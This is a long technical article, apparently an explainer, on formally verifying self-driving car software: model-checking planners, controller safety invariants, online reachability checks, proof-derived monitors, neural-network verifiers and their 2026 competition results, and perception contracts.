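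In the second crash, the planner's car indicates for two seconds while the middle lane looks empty, then moves into it. Meanwhile, a car from the far lane has been merging into the same space. The planner only checked one lane across, so it never took that car into account.

The team reproduced both crashes in simulation with the full driving software. They acknowledge that ordinary testing would also have found these faults, but with considerably more effort. That seems right, since both situations are familiar to highway drivers. The model checker's advantage is that it found the faults without anyone having to think of those situations first.

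König and colleagues also recorded how long the searches took, on average, with different numbers of other cars:

| Other cars | Bounded search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | up to about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | up to about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | up to about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 5 | up to about 5 minutes | – |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

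With up to four other cars, the bounded searches are quick enough to run whenever a programmer submits a change. The ten-car search is better left to run overnight. The full searches are slow, and the table makes them look better than they were because it omits runs the team abandoned, some after weeks. Every run in the table ended by finding a crash, so the times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove that a corrected planner has none. Two other cars were enough to reveal both faults, and adding more never revealed a new one.

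After the team fixed the two faults in a simplified planner of about 100 lines, the checker proved that the planner never runs into a car in front. König and colleagues say it is unclear what a proof like this means for a real car. The traffic model assumes perfect sensors and perfect control, and nobody has established whether one-second steps are fine enough. Replaying a false alarm in simulation exposes it, but there is no similar test for a false proof. The team therefore tried to make the simulated traffic harsher than real traffic, but they have not shown that it is harsher in every way that matters.

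### Seven cruise and lane-keeping controllers

Full searches are slow because they follow the traffic through many steps. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, found a way to look only one step ahead, using the same kind of invariant as the stop-line proof. They first computed a set *S* of safe states. From any state in *S*, the car has some permitted command that keeps it in *S*, whatever the car in front does within stated limits. They then checked whether the actual code always gives such a command:

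$$x \in S \rightarrow f(x, u, w) \in S$$

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the command that the C++ code returns, *w* is what the car in front (or the road) does, and *f* gives the state one step later. If the statement holds for every *x* and *w*, a car that starts in *S* never leaves it. The bounded model checker CBMC tests the single step and also checks for overflows and invalid memory access.

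Nenchev worked at BMW at the time, but the team took the seven controllers from published research rather than from a BMW car. Four control speed and distance, and three keep the car in its lane.

| Controller | Task | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | cruise | 10 | failed | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | cruise | 15 | failed | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | cruise | 5,521 | passed | 6.1 |
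| Neural network | cruise | 1,672 | failed | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | lane | 8 | failed | 2.5 |
| Geometric | lane | 12 | failed | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | lane | 1,521 | passed | 7.8 |

Four programs of 15 lines or fewer failed, while one of more than 5,000 lines passed. The short programs failed because of their control rules, and there is no sign of coding slips. The cruise controllers that failed braked too little when the car in front slowed down and the gap was short. The two that passed are model-predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead using the same equations and limits that define the safe set. They also consider more of the situation, such as the front car's acceleration. Sometimes the repair is easy, as with the geometric lane-keeping controller, which passed once the team doubled one of its tuning parameters.

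A failure in this table means that the car could leave the safe set, which is less serious than a crash. The safe set for cruise control assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared, whereas the worked example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows for braking at 8. The controller that passed therefore has no guarantee when the driver in front makes an emergency stop.

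The neural network had only 30 neurons in its one hidden layer, but CBMC alone reached no answer within its one-hour limit. The team then had CBMC check the surrounding code with a three-neuron network in place of the real one, and used Marabou, a solver made for neural networks, to check the real network. Marabou found a violation in about a minute.

### Checking each plan during the drive

All these checks happen before the car drives, so they have to cover every traffic situation. A car can instead check its current plan against the traffic around it. This problem is easier, but the car has only a fraction of a second to solve it. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this use of reachability analysis in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

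The space other road users could reach grows very fast. A car travelling at 20 metres per second might brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. After one second, it could be anywhere in a 5.5-metre stretch, and after three seconds, anywhere in a 48.5-metre stretch. With a few such cars nearby, hardly any plan of useful length avoids all the space they could reach.

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), solves this by demanding less of the plan. The car doesn't have to show that its whole plan is safe. It only has to show that it can follow the plan for a moment longer and still have a way out. In each planning cycle, the software does the following:

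1. It computes every position that other road users could reach while obeying traffic law, with an allowance for measurement error.
2. It takes a short first part of the plan and looks for an emergency manoeuvre that starts where that part ends. The manoeuvre must avoid all those positions and finish in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as following another car at a safe distance.
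3. If it finds one, the car drives the short part and keeps the manoeuvre in memory.
4. If it doesn't, the car carries out the manoeuvre it saved in the previous cycle.

As soon as a new plan passes, the car returns to normal driving. The car always has a checked manoeuvre in memory, so it can act safely even if a fault stops it from computing new plans. Pek had identified three weaknesses in earlier methods. They were too slow for cars that replan 20 or more times a second, they could not guarantee safety beyond the end of the plan, and many had no alternative when a plan failed. The stored manoeuvre addresses the last two. To save time, the software uses simplified models of other road users, which can move more freely than real road users. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software looks three to six seconds ahead.

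In one of Pek's simulated emergencies, a self-driving car was travelling at 20 metres per second when another car, travelling at 13.5, cut in 15 metres ahead and braked hard. The software calculated that the self-driving car had to react within 0.15 seconds and could still avoid a crash by swerving into the left lane. When Pek blocked that lane with an obstacle, the only escape was onto the hard shoulder. Pek recommends allowing self-driving cars to use the shoulder in such emergencies, which would require a change in the law.

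Another experiment combined the safety layer with a neural network that had learned by trial and error when to change lanes. The network drove in ten simulations of a busy three-lane highway, each about eight minutes long. It never crashed with the safety layer on, but crashed in nine of the ten simulations with it off, once after only 30 seconds. The network had no reason to learn to avoid collisions, because its reward depended only on its speed and the layer had prevented collisions during training. The experiment therefore shows that the layer can make even a reckless planner safe in these simulations, but it exaggerates the benefit for an ordinary planner, which would do much better without the layer than this network did.

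The Munich group also tested the method in a real car. Pek reports that in more than a hundred tests with simulated moving vehicles and pedestrians, a BMW 7 Series carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored other traffic. TUM says that for the group's 2020 study, the researchers built a virtual test environment from data recorded on drives in Munich and found that the safety layer prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. This matters commercially because a layer that kept triggering emergency stops would be useless, however good its proofs were.

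This design also reduces the amount of software that needs proof. Pek argues that only the safety layer needs certification, so developers could replace the planner as often as they like, even with a neural network. But the layer is itself a program, and Pek lists verifying its code as future work.

As in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the guarantee is only that the car will not cause an accident if everyone else obeys the law, and it depends on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly.

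### Monitors derived from a proof, and the Autoware study

A proof about a model applies to a real car only while the car behaves like the model, and a program can check that too. In the model for the stopping example, a braking car slows down at 7 metres per second squared or more, so its speed should fall by at least 0.21 metres per second in 0.03 seconds. If the drop is smaller, the road is probably slippery and the proof no longer applies. The car could then drive more cautiously. The warning would come late, though, because the program can detect the problem only once the car is braking.

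The ModelPlex method generates such monitors from proofs in differential dynamic logic, along with a proof that each monitor is correct. Ishii followed the same approach by hand for the Autoware controller, connecting a machine-checked proof to driving software that people use.

Ishii's safety and liveness theorems are both about the simplified model. The safety theorem shows that the car's speed is within a set range whenever the car is close to its waypoint. The liveness theorem shows that if the car is moving forward and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring the car there. Autoware's controller might produce a different sequence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the controller will get the car to the waypoint.

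Ishii monitored the Autoware code in simulation, because no theorem covers the code itself. The software drove 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, starting each from rest and stopping at a goal. It drove every route once in a simple simulator and once in AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. Ishii modified the controller to record the target waypoint and the car's position and speed. A script then divided the recordings into short stretches, most of them overlapping, and checked whether the car met the conditions of the proof at every step of each stretch and whether it reached the waypoint.

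The answers depend on how close the car must get to a waypoint to count as reaching it. Ishii tried position bounds from 2.5 centimetres to 1.6 metres and speed bounds from 0.1 to 3.2 metres per second, doubling the bound each time. Autoware fitted the model best at 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. With bounds of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the car met every condition and reached the waypoint in 83.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 77.3% in AWSIM. Tightening the position bound to 5 centimetres reduced these figures to 63.9% and 43.7%.

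The most encouraging result is that the monitor never gave a false assurance. In thousands of stretches, in both simulators and with every choice of bounds, the car never missed the waypoint after meeting all the conditions.

The accuracy figures describe how well Autoware usually follows its path, and do not set an upper limit on its errors. In AWSIM, about a tenth of the stretches broke a condition and also missed the waypoint by more than the bounds of 0.2 and 0.8. The figures also leave out 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recording because planning or control had failed. Runs tended to fail on turns with a radius of less than five metres, and Ishii has not established why.

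Even errors within the bounds affect other proofs. In the stopping example, a car that drives 0.8 metres per second faster than planned needs just over a metre more to stop from 17 mph. Anyone who combines the two proofs has to add that distance to the safety margin.

Ishii checked the recordings after the drives. The monitor needs little enough computation to run in a moving car, but using it there to enforce safety and proving anything about collision avoidance remain future work. A car that hit a pedestrian while following its planned path would currently pass every check.

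### What the proofs cost

Computers did many of these checks in minutes, but people had to do the rest of the work, starting with building the models. Selvaraj found that translating a single module by hand was manageable, but expects this approach to fail for larger programs. As an alternative, Selvaraj tried two algorithms that learn a model from the code. One never produced a model, and the other produced one only after simplifications that made the same-side requirement hard to express.

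With the Bosch and CARIAD tools, developers avoid most of that work. They only have to add short comments that link the code's variables to those in the traffic model. People with no experience of model checking could do this for everyday changes, while specialists handled some of the bigger ones. The traffic model takes the most work, and someone has to extend it if the planner starts to use a kind of information that it lacks.

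When a check finds a counterexample, an engineer has to replay it to see whether the fault is real. The Bosch and CARIAD model checker tends to return essentially the same counterexample until somebody fixes the fault, so one unfixed bug can hide others. König and colleagues found their two crashes in the same version of the planner only because they had forbidden the planner to change lanes in one of the searches.

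Proofs also need maintenance. Ishii's model is a slightly modified version of one that other researchers had already proved correct. Their proofs relied on features that newer releases of KeYmaera X no longer have, so Ishii had to prove everything from scratch.

Language models are likely to make some of this cheaper. Kabra and colleagues had GPT-5 write proofs for $24 or less each, but those proofs concerned models of physical systems, so that is not the cost of verifying car code. The same approach should still work with a tool like SPARK, which may be unable to finish a proof because a few intermediate contracts are missing. A language model could suggest them, and SPARK would reject any it could not prove. Language models could also do much of the translation between programming languages, although somebody would have to check that the translation was faithful.

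It will be harder to save money on checking the assumptions. Selvaraj describes two ways bad assumptions can let a faulty controller pass. In one, the controller never brakes, but obstacles in the model always move out of its way. In the other, the assumptions are so strict that the controller never needs to act. Both proofs are valid, but neither shows that the controller is safe. Selvaraj and colleagues have since worked out conditions that provably rule out these two errors. A language model used to complete a proof could easily introduce similar errors, since adding an assumption is often the quickest way to finish.

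Somebody also has to make sure that the proven property is the one that matters. Selvaraj proved that a safety controller never lets the car exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. This limit is meant to prevent collisions, but Selvaraj assumed, without proving it, that keeping to the limit is enough to do so.

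## Why camera-based perception resists proof

Proofs about stopping, following and changing lanes assume that the car's list of objects is close enough to the truth. When a neural network produces that list from camera images, proving the assumption requires a proof about the network. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to do this. The obstacles it describes include networks with up to billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a lack of formal specifications, and cameras and surroundings that are very hard to model.

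It helps to write down what one would like to prove. Let *s* be the true distance to a pedestrian, and let *e* stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as the light, the weather and the pedestrian's clothes. The street and the camera together produce an image *g*(*s*, *e*), and the network *h* estimates the distance from that image. The stopping proof needs the error to stay within some bound *r*:

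$$|h(g(s,e)) - s| \le r \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } e \text{ in the operational design domain}$$

Almost every symbol in this line causes trouble.

### No definition of a pedestrian in pixels

The formula assumes that there is a pedestrian in front of the car. A full specification would also have to cover images without one, so it would have to define which grids of pixel values contain a pedestrian. A program that applied that definition without error would already be perfect perception software.

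Definitions in words are easier to write but leave gaps. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. A child on the kerb who is about to run into the road is not yet a pedestrian by this definition, though a car should slow down for her.

In practice, engineers specify what counts as a pedestrian by example. They collect images, have people mark the pedestrians, and train the network to reproduce the marks, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification because it covers only its own examples rather than every possible input. A million labelled photographs,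 for example, do not determine how the network should classify a child in a dinosaur costume. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, developers cannot use about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics and software.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the network's output. Mitra and colleagues note that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by the colours of pixels, but easy to require that the estimated distance to the lane's centre be close to the true distance. Somebody can measure the true distance with a tape. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a formal language for perception requirements, which could express, for example, that a pedestrian in plain view must not vanish from the list of detected objects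 for half a second. Engineers can check rules like this on recorded drives. To prove them for every drive, they would also need to know which images each situation on the street can produce.

### No complete model of how the street produces images

Nobody can write down *g*, the model of the camera. The model of braking needed only one number, the rate at which the car slows, but *g* would have to include the glare of a low sun, the reflection of a red coat on wet asphalt, dirt on the lens, and the life-size photograph of a child on the side of a bus.

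Without *g*, a proof would have to cover every possible image. *CAMUS* (2019) explains that this is hopeless because any grid of pixel values is an image, very few grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. *CAMUS* suggests using a driving simulator as *g*, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws as a pedestrian. This makes the requirement precise, but a proof would apply only to the simulator's pedestrians and would also have to cover the simulator's own code.

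Mitra and colleagues describe two other substitutes for *g*. One builds the surroundings out of triangles and calculates the image that an idealised pinhole camera would record from each position. To reduce computation, the software groups positions that give exactly the same image. The largest road scenes had only up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour, although a later version is much faster. The other substitute is a second neural network, trained to generate a plausible image for any given position. Verification tools can analyse the two networks as one, but the guarantee then covers only images that the generator can produce, which could leave out a child half hidden by a car door.

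### Conditions that differ from the training data

The formula has to hold for every *e* in the operational design domain, but training images cover only some of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a network that classifies traffic signs. It correctly classified 96.5% of German signs, 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even though the Belgian and Chinese test sets contained only kinds of sign that also occur in the German one.

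Salay and Czarnecki add that the situations most important for safety are often rare, so a training set may contain few of them, and that streets can change after training ends. A new type of scooter may become popular, or a company may expand from a desert city to a snowy one.

A proof that a network's output is safe for every image in some set holds even if the network never trained on similar images, whereas the network's accuracy depends on its training data. But somebody has to choose the set, and a proof for clear weather does not cover fog. Developers also retrain their networks often, which changes *h* and invalidates the old proof. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open problem.

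### The true state is unknown during the drive

A runtime monitor can check the brakes by measuring the car's speed, but it cannot check the error in a distance estimate without the true distance *s*. If the car had *s*, it would not need the network to estimate it. Mitra and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a perception contract cannot serve directly as a monitor.

Simulation can hide this difficulty. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system in which the simulator gives the planner the exact position of everything within 60 metres, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. A real car would not detect that pedestrian. *Patronus* therefore treats its simulation scores as an upper limit on what the same planner could achieve with real sensors.

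A second sensor helps somewhat. If the camera network detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and lidar detects empty road there, one of them is wrong and the car can slow down. Agreement between the two proves less, because the same obstruction can hide a child from both.

### Networks too large for exact analysis

Even if *g* were known, there would still be *h*. An image network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

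$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula. The difficulty is the number of patterns. The cruise controller that Nenchev and colleagues checked had 30 neurons, which allows up to about a billion patterns. A network with 300 neurons can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and networks that process images are usually far larger.

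An engineer also can't check the network for mistakes the way they could check 12 lines of steering code, because its million parameters have no individual meaning. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that this rules out about three quarters of the verification methods in ISO 26262, even when a specification exists, though it hardly affects testing.

Most of the patterns never occur for inputs that are close together, so verification tools for neural networks prove claims about small regions of inputs.

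### What a neural-network verifier can prove

A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove the claim for every input in the set. For image networks, the set usually consists of all images close to one photograph, and the claim is that the label does not change:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i \ \rightarrow\ \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

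Researchers call this local robustness. If *ε* is 1/255, every colour value in the photograph may go up or down by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even for a colour photograph of a stop sign only 64 pixels on each side, the number of images within this limit has more than 5,800 digits. No tester could try them all, but a proof covers every one, including any an attacker might choose.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to demonstrate the method. Let *x* lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and let

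$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x-1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1.5-x), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose *y* is a steering command and the car is safe as long as *y* is below 1.7. The simplest verifier passes ranges through the network one step at a time. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so does *h*₁. Since 1.5 − *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so does *h*₂. Adding the two ranges puts *y* between 1.2 and 1.8, so the verifier cannot prove that *y* stays below 1.7.

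The claim is nevertheless true. Both neurons are on for the whole range, so *y* = (2*x* − 1) + (1.5 − *x*) = *x* + 0.5, which lies between 1.4 and 1.6. The simple method gave an upper bound of 1.8 because it added the largest *h*₁, which occurs at *x* = 1.1, to the largest *h*₂, which occurs at *x* = 0.9, and *x* can't have both values at once. In a network with many layers, errors like this grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

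Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. This is easy while every neuron stays on, and harder when one switches within the range. Let *x* run from 0 to 1 instead. Now *h*₁ is off below 0.5 and on above it, so its graph has a bend. The verifier replaces the bent graph with a straight line that never rises above it. Any line *α*(2*x* − 1) with *α* between 0 and 1 will do. With *α* = 0, the verifier learns only that *y* is at least 1.5 − *x*, which can be as low as 0.5. With *α* = ½, it gets

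$$y \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-1) + (1.5 - x) = 1$$

which is the exact minimum. Modern tools search for good slopes automatically, for thousands of neurons at once.

### Branch and bound

In larger networks, no choice of slopes removes all the slack. The verifier then divides the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately, a procedure known as branch and bound. Even the simplest range method can prove the steering claim this way:

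| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Below 1.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.8 | not proved, so split |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.3 to 1.6 | proved |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 | not proved, so split |
| 1.0 to 1.05 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.45 to 0.5 | 1.45 to 1.6 | proved |
| 1.05 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.45 | 1.5 to 1.65 | proved |

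The three proved pieces cover the whole range, so the claim holds. If the claim had been that *y* is below 1.55, no amount of splitting would have proved it, but the verifier could have tried *x* = 1.1, found *y* = 1.6 and reported a counterexample.

Splitting the input works when it is a single number, but for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, halving each range just once would produce 2 to the power of 150,000 pieces. Image verifiers therefore usually split on neurons. They assume in one branch that a particular neuron is on and in the other that it is off, which removes that neuron's bend in both. Each split can still double the work, so a tool may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

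### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools every year on computers of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, on 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are its results on some of the image problems, and on a small aircraft network for comparison:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
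|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (five inputs, no images) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

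The number of parameters in a perception network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is the largest in the competition, with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 values change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of 200 problems about them. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons can switch on or off within the region of allowed inputs, and transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets, and the transformer set had very few false claims that could have exposed a mistake.

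None of the traffic-sign problems ended in a proof. They involved three networks and three photographs for each, with *ε* ranging from 1 to 15 brightness steps. In 36 of 45 cases, the winner found an altered photograph within the limit that the network mislabeled. One of these networks had classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary photographs is little evidence of robustness. It is less clear how much this matters on the road, since the pixel changes caused by rain and shadows are not selected to produce the worst result.

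Object detection is closer to what a car needs, because a detector finds objects as well as naming them. The competition included a cut-down version of the YOLO detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 claims that at least one box would still identify the object with enough confidence. The network's developers had trained it to resist small alterations, which gave it an advantage. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification is not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

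The generated images come closest to the formula at the start. One network generates a camera image of a car at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The claim is that the estimate stays within a set margin of the chosen distance. With only five inputs, splitting the input space is practical, and the property is about distance, as the stopping proof requires. However, the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and a proof applies only to images the first network can generate.

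The people who propose the problems often remove the easy ones, so these proportions are not failure rates. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but that tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers for small photographs that were trained for provable robustness. One trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could also prove robustness for 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

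Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one, yet the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. The organisers would eventually like neural-network verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check, as KeYmaera X does for driving models. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds its results, which can change the answer when an output is very close to the limit.

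Progress is fast, however. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition had eight teams in 2025. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner and received no penalties. Better tools should continue to make size less of an obstacle, but they will not provide a definition of a pedestrian or a model of the camera.

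### Why a robust answer can be wrong

A proof that a network's output is the same for every image close to one photograph of a street does not show that the output is correct. If the network misses a child in the photograph, the proof guarantees that it misses her in all the other images too. The proof establishes only robustness, meaning that small changes to the image don't change the output, and a network that labels every image "empty road" also has this property.

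The competition avoids this by starting from photographs that people have labelled. The proof extends a person's judgement about one image to nearly identical images. This is useful, but the next frame from a moving car is seldom that similar. One set of competition problems deals with camera movement, but its limits on movement are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in just over a millionth of a second.

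A proof that covers only a small region around an image leaves out most of what happens on a road, but making the region larger doesn't solve the problem. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a region around a daytime image that is large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that no camera could produce. A verifier would probably find a counterexample among those, so the claim being verified would usually be false for reasons that reveal nothing about night driving.

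Proving robustness also doesn't limit the difference between the estimated distance and the true one, which the stopping proof requires. The true distance does not appear in the network. Mitra and colleagues similarly point out that verifiers relating a network's inputs to its outputs cannot prove perception contracts. Researchers can instead measure the errors, using methods such as conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate a bound that holds with a stated probability.

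### End-to-end driving networks

End-to-end networks, which turn images directly into driving commands, change each of the obstacles. Ghalan and colleagues trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at a constant 20 mph, two on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

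Their specification needs no pedestrians, because the networks only have to keep the car in its lane. The car has 67 centimetres of room on either side. If the steering is off by a small angle Δ*δ* for *T* seconds, the car drifts sideways by about

$$\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. With the team's value for *T*, a little under two seconds, an error of about 0.8 degrees uses up all the room. The requirement is therefore a limit on the network's output, which a verifier can handle. But *T* comes from measurements of the simulated highway drives, so a proof that the steering stays within the limit is not quite a proof that the car stays in its lane.

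For anything beyond lane keeping, requirements are even harder to define, because the system outputs no list of objects for them to refer to. Developers could add such a list as a second output, but they would then have to show that the steering and braking follow from it.

The networks still need a model of how images arise. Ghalan and colleagues had the simulator draw the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, for example, and then considered every blend of the two:

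$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \quad 0 \le s \le 1$$

This replaces thousands of independent pixel changes with one number, the strength of the fog. The verifier can then check every strength at 133 positions along the arterial road in minutes. It identified conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather would fail, without any further driving. It also showed that checking only the two end images is not enough, because a network can pass at both and have its worst error at a strength in between.

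A blend is still a simplification. An image halfway between a clear one and one in low sun shows every shadow half as dark, whereas real shadows move and lengthen. Ghalan and colleagues found that a standard formula for fog was also an unreliable substitute. It produced images that resembled the simulator's fog quite well, but the network reacted to them much more strongly. They also had to leave out rain, because the simulator draws it differently in every frame.

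Conditions outside the training data remain just as much of a problem. The verifier covers only the conditions somebody thought to include, such as fog, darkness and low sun. An end-to-end car also gives a monitor less to check on the road. A separate perception system might report a pedestrian at 20 metres, which the monitor can check against lidar, but a steering angle doesn't specify where any object is.

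Size becomes a bigger obstacle because the verifier has to analyse everything from image to steering at once. Ghalan and colleagues trained a network with about 107,000 neurons, then trained smaller ones to imitate it and verified only those. The smaller networks range from 5,152 neurons, with an input of 84 by 28 pixels, to 101,888 neurons. They steer along a lane at a fixed speed, with no traffic in the specification, while a commercial system does far more. An outside assessor would also need the trained parameters, which suppliers may not want to disclose, as Burgio and colleagues warn about components in general.

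*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most public evidence for the safety of these systems comes from benchmark scores, and that formal verification is much less developed. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need a separate mechanism that monitors or restricts the network while the car is driving, as Pek's safety layer does.

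## Whole-car guarantees that combine measured perception errors with proof

Nobody can yet prove, starting from the camera's pixels, that a perception network's estimates are accurate enough for the stopping proof. Several research groups therefore model the car with a description of the network's errors in place of the camera and the network. The description might be "the estimated distance is never more than 10% too high". They prove that the rest of the car stays safe under every error the description allows. Existing tools can handle the rest of the car, which consists of control code and equations of motion. The researchers then use recorded or simulated drives to check whether the network's errors fit the description.

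### Braking on an unreliable distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, towards a pedestrian who is standing still. It takes 0.2 seconds to react, including the wait for the next camera frame, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$15 \times 0.2 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 \text{ metres}$$

With perfect perception, the car could wait to brake until the pedestrian was 21.75 metres away. If perception may overestimate the distance by up to 10%, the car has to brake once the estimate falls to 1.1 × 21.75, or about 23.9 metres. While the estimate is above that, the true distance is above 21.75 metres, so the stopping proof still holds. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by up to 5 mph, where a driver can avoid speeding by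 keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

If the estimate can also be 10% too low, this margin means the car will sometimes start braking 26.6 metres away, nearly five metres before it has to.

The guarantee applies only when the error in the distance estimate is within the bound. If the estimate is 20% too high, the car starts to react at 19.9 metres and hits the pedestrian at 4.7 metres per second, or about 10 mph. If perception misses the pedestrian completely, there is no estimate to compare with 23.9 metres, so the car doesn't brake. The guarantee therefore also requires perception to detect every pedestrian within a certain range.

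At 10 frames a second, a network that breaks the bound in only 0.1% of frames does so about 36 times an hour. Most of these errors are harmless, because nobody is near the car or because the next frame is right. One missed frame at the critical moment delays braking by 1.5 metres, so a car that starts braking three metres early can tolerate two in a row. If the errors were independent, three misses in a row would happen about once in 28,000 hours. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses a child in one will probably miss her in the next.

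### Perception contracts

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define a perception contract as a rule that assigns to each true state *x* of the car a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Let *p*(*x*, *e*) be the estimate that the camera and network produce in driving conditions *e*, *c*(*y*) the controller's command when the estimate is *y*, and *f* the state one step later. The rule must meet two conditions for every *x* in a set *R* of safe states:

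$$\text{Conformance:}\quad p(x,e) \in M(x) \text{ for all conditions } e \text{ that the contract covers}$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, c(y)) \in R \text{ for all } y \in M(x)$$

Conformance means that the network's estimate is always acceptable. Correctness means that the car stays safe if its controller acts on any acceptable estimate. In the braking example, *M*(*x*) contains every estimate up to 1.1 times the true distance, and the algebra above proves correctness.

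Proving conformance would require the missing model of the camera, so researchers test conformance by comparing estimated distances with true ones. A simulator supplies the true distances. Mitra and colleagues say that collecting them in the real world takes more effort but is feasible in controlled experiments.

Nobody has to guess the 10% either, because a procedure can choose the contract. It considers only contracts under which the car is provably safe, and picks the one that fits the most recorded estimates. The permitted error can vary with the car's state, so a lane-keeping contract might allow a larger error in the middle of the lane than near its edge. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applied this approach to a simulated car on a straight road. A network called LaneNet found the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels, and other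 software calculated the car's heading and its distance from the lane's centre. The car had to stay in the lane at all times.

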